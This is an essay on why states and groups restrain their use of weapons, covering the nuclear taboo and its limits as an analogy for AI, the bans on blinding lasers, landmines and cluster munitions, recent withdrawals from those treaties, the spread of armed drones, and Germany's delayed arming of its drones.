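Fear of retaliation is a good explanation of why nuclear states have not attacked one another, but it works less well for wars against opponents without the bomb. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam, the Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan, and Britain fought Argentina, all without using nuclear weapons. This restraint has been much stronger than restraint with poison gas, which states often used against people who could not reply in kind.

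Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that a taboo explains why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. American leaders gradually came to see the weapons as unacceptable in themselves, partly because of public revulsion and campaigns against testing. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use small nuclear weapons against military targets exactly as one would use a bullet. Tannenwald finds that by the 1991 Gulf War, officials hardly considered using them.

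Self-interest could have produced much of the same restraint. In Korea, American planners found few suitable targets and wanted to save their small stockpile for a possible war with the Soviet Union. A group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that nuclear weapons would achieve little in Vietnam, and that American bases would be very exposed if the other side obtained some. Leaders may also have held back because using nuclear weapons would make it easier for others to use them against their countries later. A tradition of non-use that rests on such calculations could end if they changed.

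Experiments suggest that the American public's aversion to using nuclear weapons depends heavily on circumstances. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked people to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory. About 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 per cent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance was only 45 per cent. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, nearly 60 per cent approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it would spare 20,000 American soldiers.

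Respondents faced no consequences for their answers, and the public does not decide when to launch. Tannenwald's theory is mainly about leaders, who might behave differently when facing a real decision. Still, the experiments give good reason to doubt that voters would reliably stop a president who said a nuclear strike would save American lives. Public unease about AI weapons probably depends at least as much on the circumstances, since using one seems far less drastic than using a nuclear weapon.

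### How far the comparison with AI goes

A country that knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to make the material for it, which is hard. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and separating it took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Soviet spies obtained detailed bomb designs within a few years, but the Soviet Union still had to build plants to make the material. Such plants are expensive, and inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out.

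With AI, the software itself is worth stealing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy and distribute them. A country that steals targeting software may need only ordinary computers to use it, whereas a stolen bomb design still required uranium.

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, since few companies can make them and developers need large numbers to train the most capable models. Unlike uranium, they give off no radiation for border guards to detect. Chip controls could delay a state that wants target advice from the largest models, but they would do little to keep guidance or target-selection software off small drones, because that software can run on common commercial chips. Even uranium enrichment has become easier over time, since post-war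 centrifuges were about 50 times more efficient than the methods of the 1940s.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. Many express doubt that an inspectorate like the IAEA could keep track of software that changes quickly and is largely privately owned. Mauricio Baker is more optimistic and argues that verification might be manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. This approach seems more plausible for large data centres than for weapons in the field.

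The politics of nuclear arms control may be as hard to copy as the inspections. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead and rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The leading military AI powers have no comparable reason to stop others from arming AI systems, and several of them sell drones.

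Matthijs Maas draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear case. He concludes that norms built into institutions can slow the spread of military AI and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. But he thinks promises of meaningful human control are largely inadequate, because accidents are normal in complex military systems even when people are nominally in charge.

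Ord thinks the history of the atomic bomb can offer hints about newer technologies, but he warns against relying on it to predict how they will develop. He wrote in 2022 that the new technologies were not weapons and that the world was not on the brink of total war, so he hoped for less of an arms race. The first difference no longer holds for the AI in drones and targeting systems. Ord also judges that the atomic scientists foresaw the main dangers and tried hard to prevent them, but he can't say that their efforts did good overall.

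The long record of non-use is the hardest part of nuclear history to apply to armed AI. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and only a handful of leaders can order one, so everyone would know that a state had broken the tradition and who was responsible. By contrast, a junior officer could set a drone to select its own targets, and the people it attacked might never learn that it had done so.

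## Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Governments kept gas and nuclear weapons in storage largely because their enemies had them too. Fear of retaliation explains much less about blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. No army gave up landmines because it feared the enemy would lay them in return. Most governments that renounced these weapons did so after campaigns by charities, the Red Cross and a few small and middle-sized states, which is why opponents of autonomous weapons cite these cases so often. The ban on blinding lasers has held for three decades, and the mine ban lost no members until Russia's neighbours began to leave at the end of 2025.

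### Exploding and expanding bullets

The earliest parallel is a ban on a type of bullet. In the 1860s some armies had bullets that exploded when they hit something hard, which made them useful for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 a newer kind also exploded inside a human body. Russia offered to give these up if others did the same, perhaps hoping to stop the weapon before every army adopted it. Nineteen states agreed at St Petersburg in 1868 not to use explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The weight limit kept artillery shells legal, so armies gave up very little. At Britain's request the ban applied only in wars between the signatories, which left Britain free to use the bullets in its colonies.

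In the 1890s British officers found that their new rifle made small wounds that often failed to stop an attacker. A factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded inside the body. Critics in Parliament said in 1898 that this broke the St Petersburg declaration of 1868, and the government replied that the bullet did not explode. At The Hague the next year, Sir John Ardagh argued for Britain that a "savage" would keep charging after two or three ordinary bullets had hit him. Other delegates pointed to the declaration's wording, which Britain had approved, and extended the ban to expanding bullets. Some supported the extension because they expected it to inconvenience only the British.

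Britain accepted the ban on expanding bullets in 1907 because it worried about its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted to use them. So shame can influence a great power, at least when the power gives up little by complying. The ban on explosive bullets failed where the bullets proved useful. In 1916 British pilots fired them at German airships, because ordinary bullets passed through the gasbags and did little damage.

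### The ban on blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could see that a laser might also destroy a soldier's sight. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution at an international Red Cross conference, arguing that blinding lasers would cause unnecessary suffering and so already broke the laws of war. They also took the matter to the UN General Assembly. Most governments knew nothing of the research and thought the weapons were science fiction.

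The ICRC spent the next few years consulting experts. Campaigners argued that doctors could not repair the injury and that the psychological damage was severe. They also pointed out that no state blinded criminals, though many still executed them. The weapon had no victims yet, so the ICRC pointed to those blinded by gas in the First World War in a 1994 pamphlet called *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?* Human Rights Watch and organisations for the blind joined the campaign. Early in 1995, manufacturers advertised two kinds of blinding laser for sale, and officials could no longer say that the problem was decades away.

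The United States had been developing its own lasers, and Human Rights Watch lobbied hard in Washington. In 1995 the Pentagon cancelled its research programme shortly before the next round of talks. William Perry, the defence secretary, announced that his department would prohibit lasers intended to blind and would support the negotiations. The department later clarified that it did not want to outlaw accidental eye injuries from lasers built for other purposes.

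That October, states added a fourth protocol to the CCW. It bans using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not making or owning them.

The Pentagon had paid for research on blinding lasers and at least two manufacturers expected to find buyers, so some people with money at stake thought the weapon worth having. Sceptics say states gave up a weapon they did not need, because a laser needs a clear line of sight and a soldier who has one usually has a rifle. But that does not explain why the Pentagon changed its mind in 1995, just before the talks, and the lobbying is a better explanation.

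The narrow wording was probably just as important. Armies already owned many laser range-finders, some of which could damage eyes, and the Pentagon's clarification suggests that it would have refused any ban that covered them. Lasers that temporarily dazzle people also stayed legal, which is why Crootof thinks the ban is a poor precedent. The campaign seems to have determined when the ban came, while the weapons' low value and the narrow wording meant that armies gave up little by accepting it.

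No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since then. No state has badly needed them either, so the ban has never been seriously tested.

In *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), published by West Point's Lieber Institute, the lawyer Natalie Nunn argues for a rule with the same structure for autonomous weapons. States would ban those that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. Militaries might find this easier to accept than a complete ban because navies could keep their missile defences and air forces could keep their radar-hunting drones.

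But this distinction would be harder to maintain than the one for lasers, because a drone that can recognise trucks may need only different training data to recognise people. Trucks also have drivers, so negotiators would have to decide whether the ban covered a drone that targets occupied vehicles, which is one of the main things an army would want it to do.

### Leaving the consensus forum

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or disturbs it. It is like a crude autonomous weapon, because nobody decides whom it will kill once a soldier has laid it. Armies have used mines for more than a century to slow infantry and protect positions, and the mines keep killing people long after the war ends.

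States first tried to deal with mines through the CCW. In 1996 they strengthened its rules, including those on marking and monitoring minefields, but they could not agree on a ban because the states that used mines most also had to consent. Nunn writes that waiting for consensus there can mean accepting whatever the most reluctant states will tolerate.

In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, held a conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. At the end he invited governments to come back in fourteen months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, although no draft had been agreed. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada worked with campaigners and like-minded small and middle powers and avoided the UN's consensus rule. The United States wanted an exception for mines in Korea and did not sign after the other negotiators refused.

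On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect on 1 March 1999. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. The treaty allows no reservations. China, Russia and the United States have never joined, although all three accepted the weaker rules on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

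Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and then act like landmines. States adopted a ban on 30 May 2008 and began signing it that December, and it took effect on 1 August 2010, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026), a charity that helps people injured by these weapons. China, Russia and the United States again stayed out. Ukraine, Poland, Finland, Estonia and Latvia also stayed out of this one.

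Some governments and campaigners want to take this route for autonomous weapons. It lets supporters write a clear and complete ban, the kind that Scharre and Lamberth found most likely to last. But the states that most need the weapon can decline to join. None of the 18 countries that still produce cluster munitions, or reserve the right to, belongs to the 2008 treaty.

### What the treaties changed

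The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions publish yearly monitoring reports, and the 2026 editions give the latest figures for both treaties.

| | Mine treaty (1997) | Cluster treaty (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks destroyed | More than 55 million mines, by 94 states | 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million bomblets, by 42 states |
| Governments that recently used the weapon | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
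| Members that have left | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other leftover explosives | 1,063 |

The clearest effect of the mine treaty is the destruction of stockpiles, and some countries gave up weapons they valued. Finland did not join until 2012, because its army considered mines important for defending the long border with Russia. It then destroyed about a million of them. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

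Mines Action Canada (2026) reports no confirmed case of a member of the cluster munitions treaty using, making or transferring the weapons after joining. Someone used them in Mali, a member, in May 2026, but the monitors could not establish who. The members' record is this good partly because countries that expected to need the weapon did not join. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) notes that one of the companies involved is from Bulgaria, which is a member, so the plan may soon test the treaty again.

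For a forecast, it matters more whether the treaties also restrained countries outside them. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Open trade in them had nearly stopped by the late 1990s. Global Rift writes that even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years, and credits the treaty with making the weapon shameful. That is plausible, but the holdouts also had less use for mines in those years. The United States, for instance, was mostly fighting insurgents and had no long front line to defend. In November 2024, with Russian troops advancing in Ukraine, it approved sending anti-personnel mines there, although Ukraine was a member of the treaty.

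The evidence on cluster munitions is similar. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the campaigns' research arm, says that stigma has influenced how states behave. Its counts are the best available, but it has an interest in that conclusion. In December 2025, 25 countries outside the cluster treaty voted for a UN resolution supporting it, though the vote did not oblige them to do anything. The United States voted against the resolution for the first time, joined only by Russia. Israel had said in 2020 that its last manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States. The Monitor also found new production in eight other countries, including China, India, Poland and South Korea.

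Casualty figures are a poor measure of restraint because they depend on where wars are fought and how quickly people clear the land afterwards, as well as on how many governments obey the treaty. Monitors recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The 2025 total was the highest since 2020 and 10 per cent above 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. But ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes much of the total to two countries that never joined the treaty. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, up by more than half, largely because people were returning home after the war to places still mined.

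Cluster munition casualties are a better indicator of current use, because most of them occur during attacks. Attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 casualties in 2025, and leftover bomblets caused the other 117. Ukraine had 927 of the casualties. Tageblatt's *Bericht* (2026) reports that the total had more than tripled in a year. The total has been higher in only some years since 2010, including 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion and the monitors counted 1,172.

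### Russia's neighbours leave

Lithuania left the cluster treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. Twelve days later, Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland announced that they would leave the mine treaty, and Finland followed in April. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, according to Handicap International's *Faktenblatt Landminen* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. The mine treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals. It lost five and gained Lebanon, which leaves 162.

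All five governments said that Russia had made their region more dangerous. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), attributes Finland's decision mainly to what the country learned about Russian strategy and tactics from the war in Ukraine. It also lists political changes in Finland and the United States and Finland's population and economy among the causes. Russian minefields in Ukraine had helped to stop the Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2023. Finland therefore came to see mines as more useful, although the harm they do to civilians was no less well known.

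Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that is at war when the six-month notice period ends has to wait until the war is over. The negotiators evidently wanted to stop states from leaving when they were most tempted to use mines. In the summer of 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the rest of the war, arguing that Russia's mass use of mines created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

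The treaty does not allow members to suspend it, and the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) called Ukraine's attempt to do so unlawful. Switzerland decided that October to object formally. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reported signs that Ukraine had been laying new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones. The 2026 monitoring report found that Ukraine had used them.

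### Shame and the fear of invasion

Only five of the mine treaty's 166 members have left, but most of the others had no invasion to fear, so their staying is little evidence of whether states keep to the norm under threat. The members that share a land border with Russia are a better sample. Excluding Belarus, Russia's ally, there were seven when the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in 2022. Five of these have left the treaty, and Ukraine has tried to suspend it. Norway is the only one that has done neither. Its border with Russia is short and remote, and leaving would have been unusually embarrassing because Norway had hosted the final negotiations on the mine treaty and led those on cluster munitions.

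Shame can uphold a norm only if the people whose opinion a government values are willing to criticise it. UN officials and many delegations criticised the withdrawals, and campaigners still do. Overton (2026), of the charity Action on Armed Violence, warns in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* of civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian protections. But a Finnish government cares more about what Finnish voters and its main allies think. Finland's parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, and the United States, Finland's most powerful ally, had never joined the treaty.

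Allies that remain in the treaty can still make mines inconvenient for a country that has left. Sweden interprets its obligations strictly, so its soldiers can't plan or carry out operations that involve Finnish mines, even though the two countries expect to fight side by side. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) describes the legal risk this creates for Swedish personnel in NATO's forward land forces. But the burden falls on Sweden at least as much as on Finland, and FOI expects the allies to look for ways around the problem and does not expect Finland to give up its mines again.

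Despite their fear of invasion, none of the five countries has left the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons or blinding lasers. Those weapons would do little to help a small army hold a border, and an enemy could answer gas with gas. The mine treaty was also stricter than the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had been for Britain and France, which reserved the right to reply in kind. Finland had to go without mines even if Russia used them. A ban that lapsed once an enemy used mines might have kept Finland as a member. But members would then have wanted to keep stocks in case they needed them, and getting rid of those stocks was the treaty's main achievement.

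For a country in Finland's position, autonomous drones would probably be harder to renounce than mines, because they could help a small army cover a long border and could attack as well as defend. If Russia used them first, a government that had renounced them would face Ukraine's argument that keeping such a promise gives the aggressor an advantage. A ban resting mainly on public disapproval would therefore be weakest among the states most likely to fight.

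The mine treaty has at least slowed Finland's return to landmines. Finland had destroyed its stocks, so it now has to restart production, and it plans to build a million mines (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). It does not expect to be fully ready to use them until the end of 2027, nearly two years after its withdrawal took effect. Russia and other countries can see this happening. Using a software update to let drones select targets again would be quicker and would give no such warning.

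## Armed drones in state hands

No binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones, according to SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, so a government that wants them does not have to leave a treaty first, as Finland did before it could make mines again. The main limits have come from export rules and from political disputes within particular countries. The drones that most states have bought are large remote-controlled aircraft that return to base after a mission. A crew on the ground chooses the target and fires, so the drones don't need AI. But they are a good test of Anderson and Waxman's prediction that militaries arm machines in small steps, because several countries first flew them with cameras and no weapons.

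### From camera to missile

The Predator, an American drone, first flew in 1994 and was sending back video from the Balkans a year later. Over Kosovo in 1999, its crews could see Serbian forces but had trouble telling pilots where to find them. They could not use an orange roof as a landmark, for example, because many roofs in the towns were orange. The US Air Force therefore added a laser that could mark a target for another aircraft's bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (2009) reports that the first drone with a laser reached Kosovo 38 days later.

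After the war, officials began removing the lasers because they were "not part of the program". General John Jumper, who had pushed for them as air commander in Europe, had them put back when he took over Air Combat Command in 2000. On 1 May that year he announced that he would also arm the drone, which he called "the next logical step". The drone could already mark targets, so having it attack them as well could save time. Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* points out that his plan originally had nothing to do with terrorism.

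Jumper's staff chose the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile that weighed only 98 pounds and was already in army stocks by the thousand. The first estimate for the project was five years and $15 million, but Jumper offered three months and $3 million. Engineers chained a Predator to a concrete pad and fired a missile from it to see whether any parts would fall off, and none did. On 16 February 2001 a Predator fired a Hellfire in flight.

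One objection to arming the Predator was that it might violate the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The treaty's definition of a cruise missile covered unmanned vehicles that fly by aerodynamic lift and deliver weapons, and an armed Predator seemed to fit it. The State Department objected, but a board of State and Defense officials then decided that the wording was specific enough to exclude the drone (*Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). In December 2000, the Pentagon certified that the planned tests complied with the treaty, according to a declassified memorandum (US Department of Defense's *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (2000)).

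The CIA had other worries. It had been searching for Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan with unarmed Predators, and twice in the autumn of 2000 the operators thought they had found him. The government could not organise a strike in time, according to the Mitchell Institute (2022). An armed drone would solve that problem, but George Tenet, the CIA's director, asked who would take the shot and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with his agency doing it. The 9/11 Commission reports that two senior colleagues said they would happily pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them neither they nor he had the authority. The CIA and the Pentagon also argued over who would pay if a $3 million Predator crashed. In addition, the missile could not yet hit a moving vehicle.

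On 1 August 2001 a committee of deputies from the main departments concluded that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with a Predator in self-defence, despite a presidential ban on assassination. The committee did not settle who would authorise a strike or who would fire. On 4 September the heads of those departments agreed that the country needed the armed Predator but that the drone was not ready. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, spoke of using it in spring 2002.

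A week later al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. Three Predators left for overseas the next day, and one fired a Hellfire in Afghanistan on 7 October, the first night of the war. According to a Hoover Institution series on military technology, there had been a lot of resistance to arming the drone, but doing so seemed much less risky after the attacks. Nobody had answered Tenet's questions, but they now mattered less than killing bin Laden.

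The objectors were probably losing even before the attacks. The Commission found that their debates did little to speed up or delay the air force's engineering work. By the time senior officials discussed whether to use the weapon, it had been test-firing missiles for months. Without the attacks, the United States would likely still have used it, but somewhat later.

### From three states to more than fifty

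Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). Fortune (2016) put the number of countries at ten or more in February of that year. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann counted 18 new owners between 2011 and 2019, which would make 21 in total. But their later paper, *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz), gives the total as 18, presumably because they classified some countries differently.

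The campaign group Drone Wars UK keeps the most recent list of states with armed drones. It covers only medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones like the Predator and leaves out the small ones that explode on impact. Its *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) gives a total of 48 states in March 2025, and the November 2026 edition of its *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) lists 54. A few of those entries are doubtful. Jordan, for example, bought six Chinese drones in 2016, was unhappy with them and has reportedly withdrawn them from service.

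Some states that own armed drones have not used them. China makes and exports them on a large scale but is not known to have carried out a drone strike in a conflict. Turkmenistan may have bought its three mainly to show off at parades.

Most of the new owners bought from Turkey or China. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of the sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. Iran has supplied Russia, Ethiopia and Sudan.

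### Why American limits did not stop the spread

The American share was small partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that now has 35 members. Seven countries set it up in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also covers large drones because they can carry heavy loads over long distances. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that members should apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of any drone able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members have more discretion over smaller drones.

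The rule bound only governments that chose to follow it strictly. Neither China nor Iran is a member. China promised in 1992 to observe the guidelines, but outside experts say it has exported drones in the restricted class. Turkey is a member, but its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms.

According to DroneXL (2026), the United States refused to sell armed drones to Saudi Arabia and other Gulf monarchies in the 2010s, so they bought Chinese drones and later switched to Turkish ones. Washington approved a sale to the United Arab Emirates in 2020, but the Biden administration paused it, and by September 2022 the Emirates had reportedly received 20 Turkish TB2s.

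American adherence to the MTCR, which CNAS argues gave rise to this competition, is probably only part of the explanation. Turkey was using its own drones against Kurdish militants by 2016 and would have wanted them whatever Washington sold. Many buyers also cared about price, speed of delivery and freedom from conditions. Goxho (2026) writes that Turkey attaches no human rights conditions to its military sales in Africa, and quotes a Malian officer who praised how quickly it delivers. In 2020 the United States began treating drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the MTCR's less restricted class, but it still sold very few.

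The competition eventually led the United States to loosen its own limit. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter jets. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) reports that this opened the way for a sale of more than 100 Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, to Saudi Arabia. An American official said the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China", a remark also reported in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025). The Commerce Department relaxed its own drone rules in August 2026. As with the INF Treaty in 2000, the United States had decided that a rule written for missiles need not restrict what it did with drones.

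The limits may still have delayed the spread of armed drones while there were few other sellers. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) uses data from 1994 to 2019 to examine which countries pursued and obtained them. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and get them, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the market. Security threats such as terrorism were only part of the explanation, as countries seeking status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

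If that is right, many of the governments without armed drones in 2010 lacked them because they had nobody to buy from, not because they were refraining. The finding about democracies may be out of date, because the data stop just before Turkish drone sales rose sharply, and Poland, Romania, Croatia and Albania have all bought Turkish drones since.

### Buying and building

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, argued that industrial, organisational and infrastructural constraints make advanced drones harder to copy than people assume. The record of countries that tried to build their own mostly supports this argument. India worked on an armed drone for more than a decade and ended the project in January 2024. Indonesia gave up on its design after at least seven years. One of Taiwan's two test aircraft crashed in 2021, and the programme seemed to stall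 for two years.

But a country can buy a drone instead of copying one, and the seller can provide the skills as well. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and was using them against Armenia that autumn. Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkish contractors flew them, since there was so little time to train anyone. Indonesia has ordered Turkish drones to add to its Chinese ones. The obstacles Gilli and Gilli identified therefore limited the number of countries that could make armed drones much more than the number that could acquire them.

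Armed drones of this size are also most useful against people who cannot shoot them down. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, predicted in 2016 that such drones would rarely win wars between states because air defences could destroy them. Azerbaijan's success is a partial exception, but Ukraine's TB2s, which struck many Russian columns early in 2022, have hardly appeared since that August. Governments fighting insurgents have had less reason to fear losing drones. Goxho cites a count of 484 drone strikes in African conflicts in 2024, with more than 1,170 casualties. As with poison gas, the victims mostly could not respond with the same weapon, though some armed groups now have small drones.

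### Germany's eight-year dispute

Germany had the money to buy armed drones and friendly countries willing to sell them, so its delay was a case of restraint. The argument began in 2014, when parliament's defence committee held a public hearing. At first only the Greens and the Left party opposed arming drones. In 2016 the defence ministry decided to lease the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that can carry missiles. The Social Democrats (SPD) came out against the lease in the 2017 election campaign.

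The SPD nevertheless went back into government with the Christian Democrats in 2018, and the two parties agreed, as a compromise, that Germany would lease the drones but not arm them until parliament had considered the legal and ethical questions in detail. The Bundesministerium der Verteidigung's *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag* (2020) quotes this condition from the coalition agreement. Yet the plan already set aside €50 million for adding weapons. Tobias Lindner, a Green member of parliament, called the promised debate a farce, according to DW's *German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones*. A military that buys drones able to select targets and promises to leave that function switched off would be making much the same compromise.

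In December 2020 the SPD refused to approve the weapons, after indicating earlier that it would. Its co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said that the line between protecting soldiers and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin. He also said that parliament had not debated the issue enough. DW reports that this last claim baffled politicians on both sides, who had been debating the issue for years.

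Sixteen months later the SPD was leading a government with the Greens and the Free Democrats, and on 6 April 2022 parliament's budget committee approved 140 missiles for the Heron TPs. AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) links the decision to the shock of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The invasion surely made the decision easier to defend, but the three parties had already accepted armed drones in their coalition agreement of late 2021, even though two of them had resisted the weapon for years.

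The German coalition attached conditions to arming the drones. Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* (2022) reports that they could be used in combat only with parliament's explicit approval, and that 60 of the missiles were for training. Overt Defense (2022) adds that the crews had to be stationed in the area of operations and that two parliamentary committees had to approve binding rules for use. Keeping crews nearby directly addressed the fear of killing by joystick, since American crews had been flying armed Predators from bases in the United States since 2001. In *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig* (2022), the Christian Democrat Thorsten Frei welcomed the missiles but complained that the conditions showed distrust of the army.

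Nobody can yet say how well the conditions work, because Drone Wars UK's entry for Germany records no strike by a German crew. The conditions apply to German missions, but after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Germany made the Heron TPs it kept in Israel for training available to Israeli forces for operations in Gaza.

Public and parliamentary resistance therefore delayed Germany's armed drones by eight years and attached conditions to them, but did not keep them out permanently. In the meantime, German forces went without a weapon that the defence ministry wanted. This was fairly easy to accept because Germany faced no invasion and its allies could supply armed drones when its soldiers needed them. In Mali, where German troops flew unarmed drones, French Reapers were carrying out strikes from December 2019.

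Other European countries that began with unarmed drones also armed them or decided to. France flew unarmed Reapers for five years, then armed them and made its first strike two days after completing a test launch. Budget problems and political opposition slowed Italy, but its armed Reapers have been operational since late 2023. Spain decided in 2023 to buy missiles for its Reapers. The Dutch parliament voted to arm the country's Reapers in April 2022, the same month as the German decision, and the defence ministry confirmed in August 2026 that they were flying with weapons.

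## Weapons in the hands of armed groups

Germany's parliament held up the country's armed drones for eight years, but insurgent groups and drug cartels don't need a parliament's approval to buy weapons. Armed groups also can't join arms treaties, and most are already outlaws, so breaking one more rule makes little difference to them. When a group goes without a weapon, it may lack the money, the skill or a supplier, or it may have decided that the weapon would do it more harm than good, and only that decision counts as restraint, as it does for states.

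### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons of mass destruction and could pay for them. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a world war was coming and that only his followers would survive it. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, puts its membership at 20,000 to 40,000 worldwide, and one of its leaders estimated its wealth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion. The cult raised money by running restaurants and a computer business, charging believers for courses, and threatening to open compounds in towns unless they paid. It recruited scientists and engineers, and spent as much as $12 million on payoffs to officials in Russia.

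Asahara and more than 20 followers ran for parliament and lost. Some Japanese analysts think he then decided to overthrow the state by force. The attacks had narrower aims. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the home of three judges who were about to rule on a lawsuit against the cult. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five trains in the Tokyo subway. Olson thinks they wanted to kill as many police officers as possible, because they had learned that the police were about to raid them.

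The Tokyo attack killed 13 people, and 6,226 people reported injuries to the police, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. The Matsumoto attack killed eight. Aum also made about ten attempts to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin, which caused no known injuries. Police arrested more than 200 members within weeks of the subway attack, and Japan executed Asahara and 12 others in 2018.

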